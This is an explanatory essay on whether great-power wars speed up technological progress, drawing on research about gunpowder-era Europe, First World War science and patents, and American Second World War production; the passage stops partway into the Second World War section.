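# Whether a great-power war would speed up technology, and how long-term forecasts use such scenarios

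## What a wartime rate of technology development means

A great power is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them against its rivals, and a great-power war is direct fighting between two or more such states. Many people believe that such wars speed up technology. Most of their examples come from the Second World War, which brought radar, mass-produced penicillin, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb into use within about six years. In *War and Technology*, the historian Alex Roland (2009) calls it the first war in history in which the weapons in use at the end differed significantly from those in use at the start. The belief also appears in work on long-term dangers to humanity. In his talk *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, Brian Tse (2018) said that wars typically cause faster technological development, often with public funding, and that states accept more risk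 to get a technology first.

A forecaster who adopts that rule is assuming a wartime rate, meaning the pace of technical development in a state that has mobilised its money, scientists and factories for war, whether during the war or kept up after it. The rule runs together three claims:

1. Technology advances faster during a great-power war.
2. It stays faster afterwards.
3. The world ends up ahead of where peace would have taken it.

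Any of these can be true without the others. For example, Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025) used 125 years of American data in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* and found that after an unexpected rise in military spending, productivity and innovation fall in the first years and then rise for a long time. This is evidence that technology speeds up after a military build-up rather than during it, at least in a country that fought its wars abroad. They trace the later gain to public research and development (R&D), the only kind of public spending that still responds significantly after ten years. But they also find that surges in public R&D with little connection to war bring even larger and longer-lasting gains, so a government could in principle get the benefit without a war.

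Whether a war leaves the world ahead depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. An article in IEEE-USA InSight, an engineers' magazine, adds that long periods of peace have been too few and too short for a fair comparison, and that the inventions a war prevented are harder to see than those it produced.

### Rate and direction, frontier and catch-up

War can change the rate of invention, so that people invent more in total, or only its direction, so that the same people work on weapons instead of something else. The American Civil War changed the direction. Khan (2015), in *The Impact of War on Resource Allocation*, found that it drew inventors into military technologies while their financial returns fell. A count of military inventions alone would have shown a boom. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) gives a modern example of a change in rate, in which total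 patents rose by more than 20 percent after a jump in the military share of spending. Patents on climate technology lost ground at the same time, so the direction changed too. The estimates are noisy, though, and in a smaller sample of NATO countries the effect on all patenting may be negative.

A wartime change in the direction of technology development can outlast the war. Nintil's *Was World War II good for growth* suggests that nuclear power's military origins favoured reactors suited to submarines over designs better for generating electricity on land.

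Another distinction is between frontier growth, which comes from knowledge or methods new to the world, and catch-up growth, which comes from rebuilding what was lost or adopting what others already know. British physicists moved the frontier when they developed the cavity magnetron, the device that made compact, powerful radar possible. American laboratories received it from a British mission in 1940, so they were catching up on that device, however fast their own work then went.

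Rebuilding can produce very high growth rates without any new knowledge. An economy that loses 30 percent of its output and regains it in five years grows by about 7.4 percent a year, but only returns to where it began. Khan describes rapid catch-up growth after the Civil War. A forecaster who mistook such growth for a faster pace of technological progress and extrapolated it for decades would greatly overestimate future growth.

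### Measuring technical progress

Economists usually measure technical progress in an economy by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Its growth is whatever remains of output growth after subtracting the part that extra machines and extra work account for:

TFP growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth

Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, uses weights of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for hours worked, which roughly match the shares of income going to capital and to workers. If output grows by 5 percent in a year, capital by 4 and hours worked by 2, then total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 5 − 1.2 − 1.4 = 2.4 percent. The subtraction matters in wartime because a mobilised economy adds many workers and machines, so output can rise sharply while TFP falls. Field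 finds that TFP in American manufacturing was lower in 1948 than in 1941.

This remainder reflects more than technology. Idle shifts and late deliveries lower TFP even when technology is unchanged. Using 150 years of data from 60 countries, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) find in *The Price of War* that TFP declines sharply in a war site, a country where the fighting takes place. Disruption alone could explain much of that decline. New knowledge also takes time to affect TFP. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) find that extra American funding for civilian research produces a clear rise in business TFP only after eight to fifteen years, by which time most wars are over.

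Output is also hard to measure when the buyer is a government at war. Statisticians have to separate higher prices from better goods, and in 1944 roughly 40 percent of American manufacturing went into munitions, which were never sold in a real market. Field compares two heavy bombers. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24, but it flew farther, carried more and had a pressurised cabin and a computer-based system for aiming its guns. Bomber prices did not rise if one B-29 counts as three B-24s, but they rose by half if it counts as two, which also makes measured B-29 output a third lower. Officials at the time had no way to determine the right ratio and assumed that munitions prices were flat.

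The same example shows that costs can fall in almost every month of a war without any gain over the whole war. For many wartime goods, unit costs fell as producers gained experience of making the same thing, an effect called learning by doing. But a factory that switches from one bomber to the next loses part of that experience and starts again from a high cost.

Patent counts measure invention more directly, but wartime secrecy can hide patents. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat 2022) describes how Congress in 1940 let the US patent office order inventors to keep their applications secret. At the height of the war, these orders hid more than half of the patents in fields such as radar, atomic energy and cryptography, and in some cases 90 percent. A count by grant date would therefore show too little invention during the war and too much after it, once the office lifted the orders. A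 simple count also gives a trivial improvement the same weight as penicillin, and doesn't show whether anyone used the invention.

### How war could speed invention or slow it

The most obvious way war could speed up invention is by increasing spending on research. Gross and Sampat (2021) argue in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* that in an emergency, spending too much on research does far less harm than spending too little. Governments therefore fund work they would refuse to fund in peacetime. Because the need is urgent, they fund rival methods at the same time, as the United States did with several ways of separating uranium, and build factories before anyone knows whether the product will work. The armed forces are also a guaranteed buyer, so firms do not risk developing something nobody wants.

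The case is weaker for pooled patents, which could spread a new method faster by letting firms use one another's inventions. In *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, Gross and Sampat (2021) point out that making penicillin or synthetic rubber in bulk took costly know-how that a patent licence could not transfer. They also note that several leading American firms refused war research contracts under which they might lose their patent rights.

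Tolerance of risk may matter as much as money. Readers of Crooked Timber, a group blog, debated why the B-29 went from conception to mass production in about four years when a modern fighter takes decades. One commenter, Zamfir, replied that the air force put the B-29 into service long before it was ready by peacetime standards, and that its engines kept catching fire throughout the war. On this view, wartime development is faster partly because the standard for calling something finished is lower.

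War can also slow technology development. It kills researchers, such as the British physicist Henry Moseley, who died at Gallipoli in 1915, and drives others abroad. When researchers flee, their home country loses their knowledge, though another country may gain it. Bombing destroys the work itself. Allied raids wrecked the early computers of the German engineer Konrad Zuse, who did not resume work for years. Secrecy keeps inventions off the market and stops other people from building on them. Federle and colleagues find that war also harms the economies of countries that trade with the place where it is fought. Firms in those countries can lose the customers and supplies they need to develop anything new. Shortages sometimes push inventors towards substitutes, but this mainly changes what they work on, not how fast technology advances.

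War also slows technology development by diverting talent. James Conant, who helped run American war research, wrote that advances in pure science were mostly suspended during the war. Sir Henry Tizard, who had championed radar and advised the British air ministry on science, said in 1948 that war gives certain branches of science a special stimulus while "on the whole the advance of knowledge is slowed". The historian David Edgerton, writing for Imperial College London, agrees with Tizard and thinks that war has probably slowed the key civil technologies. He concedes that nobody can be certain, because the debate has relied on assertion and anecdote.

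### The opportunity-cost argument and the reply

In 2015, the economist John Quiggin turned the worry about diverted talent into a general argument in *War and technological progress*. He starts from the usual examples of penicillin, nuclear energy, computers and jet aircraft. In each case, he says, scientists had done the underlying research in the 1920s and 1930s, and the war brought a massive push to apply it on an industrial scale. Quiggin argues that the opportunity cost of this push, meaning what society gave up to supply the people and money, was largely research of the kind that had made the inventions possible. On this view, war favours development at the expense of research, and the quick gains are easier to see than the later discoveries that were never made.

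Quiggin was careless with some details, such as his claim that the war produced hundreds of thousands of jet aircraft. Readers pointed out that the real number was in the thousands at most. This error doesn't undermine his argument, whose weak point is its assumption about where the resources came from.

Zamfir argued on Crooked Timber that the war effort consumed far more than basic research had ever used, so most of the resources must have come from lower household consumption and postponed investment. Another reader, Quite Likely, said that societies consistently spend too little on science and that a war moves them closer to the right amount, which could make this shift a gain. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow had argued around 1960 that private markets underfund research because its results are uncertain, hard to divide into saleable pieces and easy for others to copy.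 Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return on American government research outside defence at 140 to 210 percent, a sign of severe underfunding. If peacetime research is that underfunded, war may increase research effort as well as divert it.

The strength of the reply depends on which version of peace the war is compared with. A well-run government could have paid for the same research without a war, as Quite Likely accepted. But a forecaster needs to know what governments would have done, and judging by the record, they would have spent less. The reply also holds better for money than for people. A treasury can raise a research budget tenfold in a few years by cutting consumption, but it cannot train ten times as many physicists in that time, so at first most of the added physicists have to come from other work.

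Fieldhouse and Mertens find that extra American defence R&D spending goes mostly to development and product improvement. They detect little evidence of lasting productivity gains within fifteen years, although their defence estimates are imprecise and the benefits may take longer. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) find that 10 percent more government-funded R&D brings 5 to 6 percent more private R&D across industries in rich countries and firms in France, and that the private research induced by defence money raises productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens also see private R&D rise after a defence increase, but the rise later reverses. Both studies mostly cover peacetime budgets or limited wars, and neither establishes what total mobilisation would do.

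*The Economics of War* (2026) combines the arguments that military spending helps and hurts growth in one equation. Growth depends on (1 − m) × (1 + φm − χm²), where m is the share of output that goes to the military. The first bracket shrinks as m rises because civilians cannot invest what the military takes. In the second, φ measures how strongly military spending stimulates invention, and χ measures how quickly distorted priorities and diverted scientists undo that benefit. A small military share raises growth only if φ is greater than 1, and with χ above zero the gain eventually turns into a loss as m rises. A modest standing defence budget could therefore help growth while full mobilisation hurts it. The model leaves out inventions that outlast the war, because it assumes that productivity depends only on current military spending and falls back when peace returns.

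### Why forecasters need an answer

Any scenario that contains a war must assume some pace of progress after it, and leaving the peacetime rate unchanged is an assumption too. *Great power conflict*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the long-term consequences of such a war are so hard to evaluate because it is unclear what technological progress would look like afterwards, with or without a collapse of civilisation. The pace determines how long survivors of a nuclear war would take to rebuild industry. In estimates of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects), it affects how soon more dangerous weapons arrive. In forecasts of advanced AI, it changes the predicted arrival date. A technology thirty years away at the peacetime rate would arrive in fifteen years if war doubled the pace, and in sixty if war halved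 it.

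## Gunpowder and repeated war in Europe before 1800

The states of western Europe fought one another almost continuously from the late Middle Ages to 1815, which provides a much longer record of repeated war between rivals than the twentieth century does. Gunpowder weapons originated in China and reached Europe around 1300. By the late seventeenth century, European armies used them better than anyone else, and rulers across Asia were hiring European gunfounders and officers. The economic historian Philip Hoffman argues in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (2011) that frequent war among similar states produced this lead by making weapons steadily cheaper and better for centuries.

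### Prices and firing rates

A gun can become cheaper because metal and labour become cheaper, or because gunmakers learn to use less of them. Only the second is technical progress. To isolate it, Hoffman compared weapon prices with the cost of skilled labour, metal, wood and capital. Where weapon prices fell faster than those costs, he counted the difference as growth in total factor productivity (TFP). This works only if gunmakers competed on price, and most worked in small workshops in a trade that was easy to enter. As a check, he also compared weapon prices with those of spades in England and lathing nails in France, civilian products whose manufacture changed little.

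| Weapon | Period | TFP growth, from input costs (% a year) | TFP growth, relative to spades or nails (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| English gunpowder | 1515–1791 | – | 0.8 |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| French gunpowder | 1359–1765 | – | 0.3 |

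These rates were high for the period, though they look low today. Long-run productivity growth before industrialisation rarely exceeded 0.1 percent a year, and Britain's was only 0.1 to 0.35 percent even during the Industrial Revolution. At 0.6 percent a year, the price of French artillery relative to the cost of its inputs fell to about a seventh of its starting level over 322 years. Part of that fall came from a one-time switch from bronze to much cheaper cast iron.

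The fastest growth came when a weapon was new. In Frankfurt between 1399 and 1431, total factor productivity in making early handguns grew by 3 percent a year, faster than in British cotton textiles during the Industrial Revolution. Metalworkers were learning to cast the guns with less copper, which was risky at a time when cannons often exploded. Price records for most other weapons begin later, so they probably miss a similar early burst of growth.

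Prices also don't reflect most improvements in quality. A French infantry unit in 1600 had about 0.4 handguns per soldier, since many men carried pikes. Each gun could fire once a minute and misfired half the time, which gives 0.2 successful shots per soldier per minute. By 1700 the flintlock had cut misfires to a third of shots, and the bayonet had let armies replace pikemen with musketeers, so the rate was 0.67. By 1750 the ramrod and the paper cartridge had raised it to 2.0. This tenfold rise averages 1.5 percent a year.

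Some of the price estimates rest on very little data. The comparison of English muskets with spades uses seven prices, and the 0.1 percent for French muskets is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A bigger problem for estimating a wartime rate is that none of the calculations includes a measure of war or separates war years from peace years. They show that weapons improved for centuries in a region that was nearly always fighting. The claim that war caused the improvement depends on comparison with other regions, where price data are even scarcer. In the early seventeenth century, muskets cost three to nine times as much relative to food in China as in France and England, but this estimate comes from only a handful of prices. The pattern of trade is stronger evidence, because advanced weapons and the experts who made them moved from Europe to Asia and not the other way.

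### The tournament model

Competition alone cannot explain the improvement. Hoffman points out that French farmers sold in highly competitive markets with almost no productivity growth, and that eighteenth-century south-east Asia had military rivalries without much military innovation. In his view, Europe was unusual because its wars formed a tournament, a contest in which the winner takes a prize and the losers get nothing. He sets out a formal version in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*

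Two rulers can fight over a prize worth P, which for European kings meant glory as well as revenue from conquered land. A ruler who takes part pays a fixed cost b to set up an army and a tax system. He then chooses an amount of military spending z, measured in units of men and equipment that cost him c each. His chance of winning equals his share of the total, so ruler 1 can expect to gain:

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

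He adds units until the next one costs as much as the extra chance of winning is worth. For ruler 1 this happens when P × z₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁, and for ruler 2 when P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂. Adding the two equations gives P/(z₁ + z₂) = c₁ + c₂, so total spending is:

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

A larger prize therefore raises military spending, and higher costs reduce it.

Both rulers will fight only if the weaker one expects to at least break even. Suppose ruler 2 has the higher unit cost. Dividing one equation by the other shows that z₁/z₂ = c₂/c₁, so his chance of winning is c₁/(c₁ + c₂). Putting this into his expected gain leaves P × c₁²/(c₁ + c₂)² − b, which is zero or more when:

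P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

With a fixed cost of 10 and equal unit costs, ruler 2 fights only if the prize is worth at least 40. If his unit cost is three times ruler 1's, the prize must be worth at least 160. If it is worth less, he stays out, and ruler 1 takes the prize without a fight, spending only the fixed cost.

Spending leads to innovation because armies learn by using their weapons. In the model, each unit of spending gives a ruler one more chance to find an improvement, and the best improvement found becomes the standard. The other rulers then copy the winner, so the next war starts with better weapons.

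These chances bring diminishing returns. If every possible improvement between zero and some upper limit is equally likely, an army's best result averages 80 percent of the limit after four tries, 90 percent after nine and 95 percent after nineteen. More fighting cannot keep progress going for long unless new knowledge raises the limit. Gunpowder was a young technology in 1400 with much room for improvement, which may be why four centuries of war did not use up all of that room.

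### When the tournament stops

In the model, military innovation can stall for several reasons. One ruler may defeat all the others. Japanese armies discovered volley fire, in which rows of musketeers take turns to shoot and reload, about 20 years before western Europeans did, but the Tokugawa shoguns then unified the country and ended the contest. The prize may also be too small to justify the expense. Rulers in eighteenth-century India fought often, but Hoffman argues that raising taxes was too politically difficult for them to spend as Europeans did. Finally, the new weapon may be of little use against the main enemy. China's most dangerous opponents were mounted nomads from the steppe, and early guns did little against fast-moving cavalry.

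China is the best case for judging how a dominant victor affects later innovation. Peter Turchin, in a review of Hoffman's later book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, agrees that Chinese guns developed quickly only when the country was divided, mainly in the wars between one dynasty and the next, and stagnated once a new dynasty unified it. The historian Tonio Andrade similarly argues in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Ways of War* that the Qing dynasty became so dominant that its once dynamic military technologies declined. By the time Britain attacked in 1839, China had fallen far behind.

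The sources disagree about how much of Europe's lead frequent war explains. According to Reed College's account of his work, Andrade counted conflicts and found that China and Europe fought at about the same rate from 1300 to 1750, after which China had a long peace under the Qing. Hoffman thinks Europe was ahead by the late seventeenth century. If he is right, the frequency of war cannot explain the early lead, so the explanation must be the kind of enemy each side fought. Turchin thinks Europe pulled ahead in 1700 or perhaps even 1800. If the later date is right, the Qing peace could explain much more of the lead.

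Turchin also rejects Hoffman's claim that European rulers were unusually keen on glory. Genghis Khan and Timur valued it too, and where losing a war can destroy a state, the states that survive will be the warlike ones. Europe had more than 500 independent states in 1450 and around 30 in 1914. His objection changes the prize in Hoffman's model but doesn't affect the rest of it.

The model predicts that military innovation would continue after a great-power war if the rivals survive, but that there would be little if one side wins outright. Even a surviving rival may stop competing. With a fixed cost of 10 and a prize worth 100, the weaker side competes only while its unit cost is less than about 2.2 times the stronger side's. A war that ruined one economy and spared the other could push the ratio above that limit without any conquest. If the war instead doubled both sides' unit costs, both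 would keep competing, but total spending would halve.

The prediction is less reliable for states that can improve weapons without using them in battle. Walter Scheidel (2017), in another review of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, notes that research sustained military innovation during an armed peace in nineteenth-century Europe, and the superpowers competed in the same way after 1945. With modern laboratories, innovation seems to depend more on the presence of a threatening rival than on war itself. A victor with no remaining rival would lose that motive too, though it might continue some research for fear of a future challenger.

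### A test over almost 10,000 years

In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues looked for the causes of military progress across the world from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. They used Seshat, a database of past societies, to follow 35 areas of roughly 100 by 100 kilometres. For each of the 373 political units that had held these areas, from villages to empires, they recorded which of 46 military technologies it used, such as types of armour, projectiles and fortifications. They combined these records into a score for each area in each century and tested which conditions predicted the score a hundred years later.

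The strongest predictor was the area's previous score. World population, the spread of iron and cavalry, and closeness to the Silk Routes also predicted higher scores, as did speaking a language related to that of a well-armed society. Farm yields had a weaker effect that did not appear in every check. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect.

This last result fits Hoffman's argument, since it suggests that a state's weapons depend more on the states it deals with than on its own resources. The effect of cavalry fits too, because Turchin and colleagues interpret it as an arms race between steppe nomads and the farming societies they threatened. But the study has no direct measure of how often or how intensely societies fought. Closeness to the Silk Routes could matter because of rival armies or because traders carried ideas, and the data cannot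 separate the two. The data also do not distinguish inventing a weapon from copying it, so much of the measured progress is societies adopting weapons that others already had. Scores taken once a century cannot show whether technology sped up during a particular war.

The population result suggests that very destructive wars could slow invention. It supports an older model in which technology grows in proportion to population multiplied by the existing level of technology, because more people means more potential inventors. If that were exactly right, a war that killed half of humanity would halve the pace of invention, however badly the survivors wanted new weapons. However, Turchin and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something else that rose along with population.

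### Better guns and the rest of the economy

Even if war improved guns, it may have done nothing for technology in general. Hoffman takes this objection seriously and, as Daudin (2016) notes in a review, does not argue that war and conquest made Europe richer. French military spending in 1752, a year of peace, was between 3 and 7 percent of national output. If a sector makes up 5 percent of the economy and its productivity grows by 1 percent a year, it adds only 0.05 percentage points to overall annual growth. That was not trivial by the standards of the time, but the true contribution was smaller because much of the money went to soldiers' pay and food rather than weapons.

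Hoffman concludes that the destruction of capital and the disruption of trade outweighed the growth in the military sector. He also asks whether war delayed industrialisation by drawing talented people into destructive work. But war also had benefits. Gunmaking may have improved metallurgy and machining, navies protected merchant ships, and government borrowing for war helped create financial markets. Britain probably gained most from these benefits, because it escaped most of the harm that armies did on the continent.

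Nobody has added up these costs and benefits, so the net effect on civilian technology is unknown. Hoffman suggests that western Europe may have industrialised rapidly after 1815 because a century of relative peace freed inventors for civilian work. The timing fits the continent better than Britain, where industrialisation was well under way before the wars with Napoleon ended.

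## The First World War and the breakup of international science

People were already crediting the First World War with decades of progress before it ended. In *World's Scientists in Life-and-Death Race*, a newspaper article of 21 April 1918 republished by the website Sunday Magazine, a journalist reported that discovery and invention had advanced more in four years than in the previous four decades. The journalist cited the aeroplane, chlorine antiseptics and a practical way of turning nitrogen from the air into useful compounds, and wrote that without the war the world would probably "have had to wait a generation or two" for them.

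### Ammonia, aircraft and radio

The nitrogen example is the weakest. The German chemist Fritz Haber had shown by 1909 how to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure, and the chemical company BASF opened a factory using the process in 1913. When a British blockade during the war cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, the usual raw material for explosives, Germany built a second, much larger ammonia works. Germany's enemies could not simply copy the process, because BASF's patents described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures but left out how to prepare the catalyst. Moser and Voena (2012) note in *Compulsory Licensing* that American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process, which was catch-up growth.

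Aircraft were improving quickly before the war. The official speed record rose from 77 kilometres an hour in August 1909 to 204 in September 1913. The first new record after the war, in February 1920, was 275. Speed is only one measure, and the war also brought mass production, more reliable engines and thousands of trained pilots. In June 1919 two British airmen flew a converted bomber nonstop across the Atlantic. But a newspaper had offered a prize for an Atlantic flight in 1913, and the American manufacturer Glenn Curtiss had built a flying boat for an attempt in the summer of 1914. The war ended that plan, and nobody knows whether it would have worked.

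The key component in radio was the vacuum tube, which dates from 1906 and amplifies weak signals. American engineers used improved tubes to send speech from Virginia to Paris in 1915, before the United States entered the war. Armies and navies then ordered standardised tubes in very large numbers. The American government also accepted liability for patent infringement, so manufacturers could combine parts that rival firms had patented. Public broadcasting spread from 1920 and benefited from both changes. But the war had also held broadcasting back, because in 1917 the government closed private stations, including one that the inventor Lee de Forest had used to broadcast music.

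In all three cases the basic invention came before 1914, and wartime spending funded large-scale production. Quiggin described the same pattern for the Second World War. The First World War probably brought forward the widespread use of aircraft and radio by some years. An advance of a generation or two is not plausible, because these technologies were already developing so fast in peacetime.

Field cites a 1946 finding by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that labour productivity in American manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914. Four decades of progress should have raised it, and destruction cannot explain the fall because there was no fighting on American soil. The comparison is crude, since 1919 was a year of strikes and of conversion back to civilian production, and both can lower output per worker while technology improves. The fall is good evidence against a quick, general speed-up,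 but it cannot rule out benefits that reached factories later.

### How scientists lost touch with one another

The war also divided world science into two hostile camps. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies how this affected research. Before 1914, scientists had increasingly worked across borders, and German scientists had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto supporting their country's military actions. Allied scientists responded with hostility that outlasted the fighting. They founded an International Research Council that excluded scientists from Germany, Austria and the other Central Powers, and in 1922 its Allied majority rejected a proposal from neutral scientists to admit the excluded scientists.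 The boycott formally ended in June 1926.

During the war, journals arrived late or not at all. Iaria and colleagues measured the delays using the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each issue. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in 1921–23. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Organisers barred Germans from every international conference in 1919 and from about half as late as 1925.

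Citations indicate how far the war cut scientists off from enemy research. After 1914, the share of references to recent research from the enemy camp fell by 0.22 relative to the share for research from the author's own country. This fall equals about 85 percent of the prewar share, although part of it comes from authors citing more work from home. For foreign research from the author's own camp, the fall was 0.07. Scientists went on citing enemy research published before the war much as before, which suggests that they weren't refusing to cite enemy papers they had read. Iaria and colleagues therefore conclude that most authors did not know about the newer work.

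### What isolation did to discovery

Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on enemy research to different degrees, because a simple comparison of scientific output before and after 1914 would mix the loss of foreign research with conscription, war work and other disruptions. In American biochemistry, 32 percent of prewar citations to frontier research went to work from the future enemy camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6 percent in American biology. Biochemists and biologists lived in the same country and went through the same war, so if biochemists' output fell further, lost access to German research is a likely reason.

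They applied this comparison to 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, following their papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. In simplified form, they estimated:

papers per year = β × (prewar reliance on enemy frontier research) × (1 after 1914, 0 before) + scientist effect + year effect + other controls

The scientist effect removes lasting differences in ability, and the year effect removes changes that affected all scientists equally. β then measures the extra change among those who had relied on the enemy camp. Frontier research here means the most-cited 1 percent of papers in each field, counting citations up to the present.

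American biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had followed that of American biologists. Italian physicists, who had depended on enemy research more than almost anyone, lost an estimated 55 percent of their output relative to a field that used only frontier research from home. In the most dependent fields, a scientist's chance of producing work that led to a Nobel nomination fell from about one in a thousand per year to almost zero. Output fell 5 to 15 times as much in absolute terms among prolific scientists as among their less productive colleagues. The dependent fields had not caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

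The effect on technology is harder to see because Iaria and colleagues measured it indirectly, without counting the scientists' own patents. They counted how often words that a scientist had introduced in the title of a paper appeared in American patents granted 15 to 30 years later. "Magnetron", which an American physicist introduced in 1923, eventually appeared more than 9,500 times. Scientists in fields such as American biochemistry introduced fewer words that later appeared in patents after 1914 than scientists in fields such as American biology did. The difference was 0.05 standard deviations, half the size of the fall in papers on the same scale.

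War work could have caused some of these losses if the fields that depended on foreign research were also the most heavily mobilised. But the results barely change when Iaria and colleagues leave out chemists, whom governments recruited to develop poison gas. More than 6,500 obituaries also show no excess of wartime deaths among scientists who had relied on foreign research. A more important limitation is that the method measures only relative losses. The average scientist in the sample also published less during the war and the boycott, but the study cannot show how much of that decline came from isolation.

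### Seizing German patents

While the boycott excluded German scientists, the American government was giving American firms access to German technology. German companies had received 70 percent of the American patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 and its later amendments, the government seized all enemy-owned patents. From 1919, the Chemical Foundation licensed them cheaply to any American firm that applied. Economists call licensing without the owner's consent "compulsory licensing".

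Moser and Voena compared narrow categories of chemistry in which American firms took at least one licence with categories in which they took none. Their data cover 128,953 American patents from 1875 to 1939 in 7,248 categories, 336 of them licensed. After 1918, American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed category than in the others, compared with an average of 0.62. They put the overall increase at about 20 percent. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase, so a general boom in those branches of chemistry is an unlikely explanation. When each patent is counted only in its main category, the increase falls to 8 percent and is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although each additional licence still has a clear effect.

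The gains came slowly because a patent did not contain everything a manufacturer needed to know. They first became clear in patents granted in 1927 and were largest in the 1930s. The chemical company Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. Another firm bought the American machinery and patents of the drug maker Bayer but could not work out how to make Bayer's 63 drugs, since the German supervisors had been jailed or deported. Firms had to learn by doing, and Du Pont's own licences raised its patenting about four times as much as other firms' licences did.

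Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, found that German inventors patented more in fields where they had lost their American rights. They divided 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930 into 212 fields, 101 of which contained a patent that an American firm had licensed. After 1918, German inventors applied for 2.97 more patents a year in those 101 fields than the trend in the other fields would predict. This was a 28 percent rise over the earlier average of 10.77, and the final version of the study, *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation* (2017), reports the same figure.

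Some of the new patents may have been defensive filings of little technical value. German patent holders had to pay rising annual fees, so Baten and colleagues used patents kept in force for at least five years as a sign of quality. The number of such patents rose by 17 percent. The largest exception was azo dyes, the field with the most licensed patents, where German patenting fell from about 29 a year to 24. Baten and colleagues point out that the end of wartime demand had left dye makers with too much capacity.

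### Why both sides could invent more

American firms gained because licences let them make products legally, and making the products taught their chemists enough to improve on them. The German gain probably came from competition, according to Baten and colleagues. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year from an old dye and could earn 12 from a better one. If its patent on the old dye is safe, inventing the better one adds only 2. If rivals can make the old dye and have driven its profit to zero, a better dye that earns only 8 adds the full 8.

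German data fit this explanation. The rise in patenting was largest in fields that a few firms had dominated before 1919, where new competition would make the most difference. More German firms also entered the licensed fields. Many had never patented in chemistry before, so the increase did not come only from chemical firms switching fields.

Two conditions probably helped. The Americans had seized only American patents, so German firms still owned their rights at home and could expect to profit from new inventions. The firms also saw the seizure as a single event. Baten and colleagues warn that firms expecting repeated confiscation might invest less in research. A long period of hostility in which rival blocs repeatedly seized each other's patents might therefore have the opposite effect.

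### Hostile blocs and the rate of discovery

The American gain in the patent studies came from knowledge crossing the divide, not from the division of the world itself. It therefore fits the losses that Iaria and colleagues found when knowledge stopped crossing. The gain also didn't require a war, since governments can order compulsory licensing in peacetime, although the war supplied the political will to do it on this scale.

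The division very probably slowed basic research overall. Iaria and colleagues found losses among scientists who had relied on enemy work, and no sign that isolation led to better ideas that offset those losses. Paper titles from the two camps became less alike, which could have been useful if each side had explored something the other had missed, but the most isolated fields produced fewer papers in total and fewer important ones.

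No one can turn these results into a single figure for world science. Suppose two blocs each publish half the papers in a field, and one loses a third of its output because it depended on the other. World output in that field then falls by a sixth, plus whatever the other bloc loses. The fall would be smaller in fields where each bloc had its own leading researchers, and larger where both depended heavily on each other.

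Scientists still made major discoveries. Physicists worked out quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s, largely in Germany and neutral Denmark, while the boycott was still in force. Neutral countries kept some scientific exchange going. Their scientists went on citing foreign work at the usual rate, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr lectured at the German university of Göttingen in 1922 to an audience that included the young Werner Heisenberg. A split that left no neutral centres of research could do more damage. But papers now travel over the internet instead of by ship, so a future war might disrupt scientists' access to enemy research less than their ability to train and work together.

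## American war production, 1941–1948

Labour productivity in American manufacturing was lower after the First World War than before it, so people who expect war to speed up technology usually cite the Second. American factories built more than 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and 1945, including 96,318 in 1944. Eighteen shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships, which were plain cargo vessels based on a British design of 1879. The labour needed for each plane or ship fell steeply as production went on. Almost all the fighting took place outside the United States, so the American figures show the effects of mobilisation without the destruction that fighting causes.

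In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon wrote that the war was perhaps the most important cause of the great mid-century leap in American productivity. He argued that firms learned to produce efficiently while struggling to fill enormous orders, and that they kept what they had learned: "People do not forget." He thought the gains in the shipyards were typical of manufacturing as a whole. Field (2018) quotes these passages to dispute them in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*.

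### Field's calculation

If war production had made factories lastingly more efficient, manufacturing TFP should have been higher after the war than before it. Alexander Field therefore compares 1941 with 1948. When the United States entered the war in December 1941, it had done barely 5 percent of its military spending for 1940–45 and built only one in twelve of the aircraft it would produce in that period. By 1948 it had demobilised, and unemployment was 3.8 percent. Factories mostly made civilian goods in both years, so the comparison largely avoids the problem of valuing bombers.

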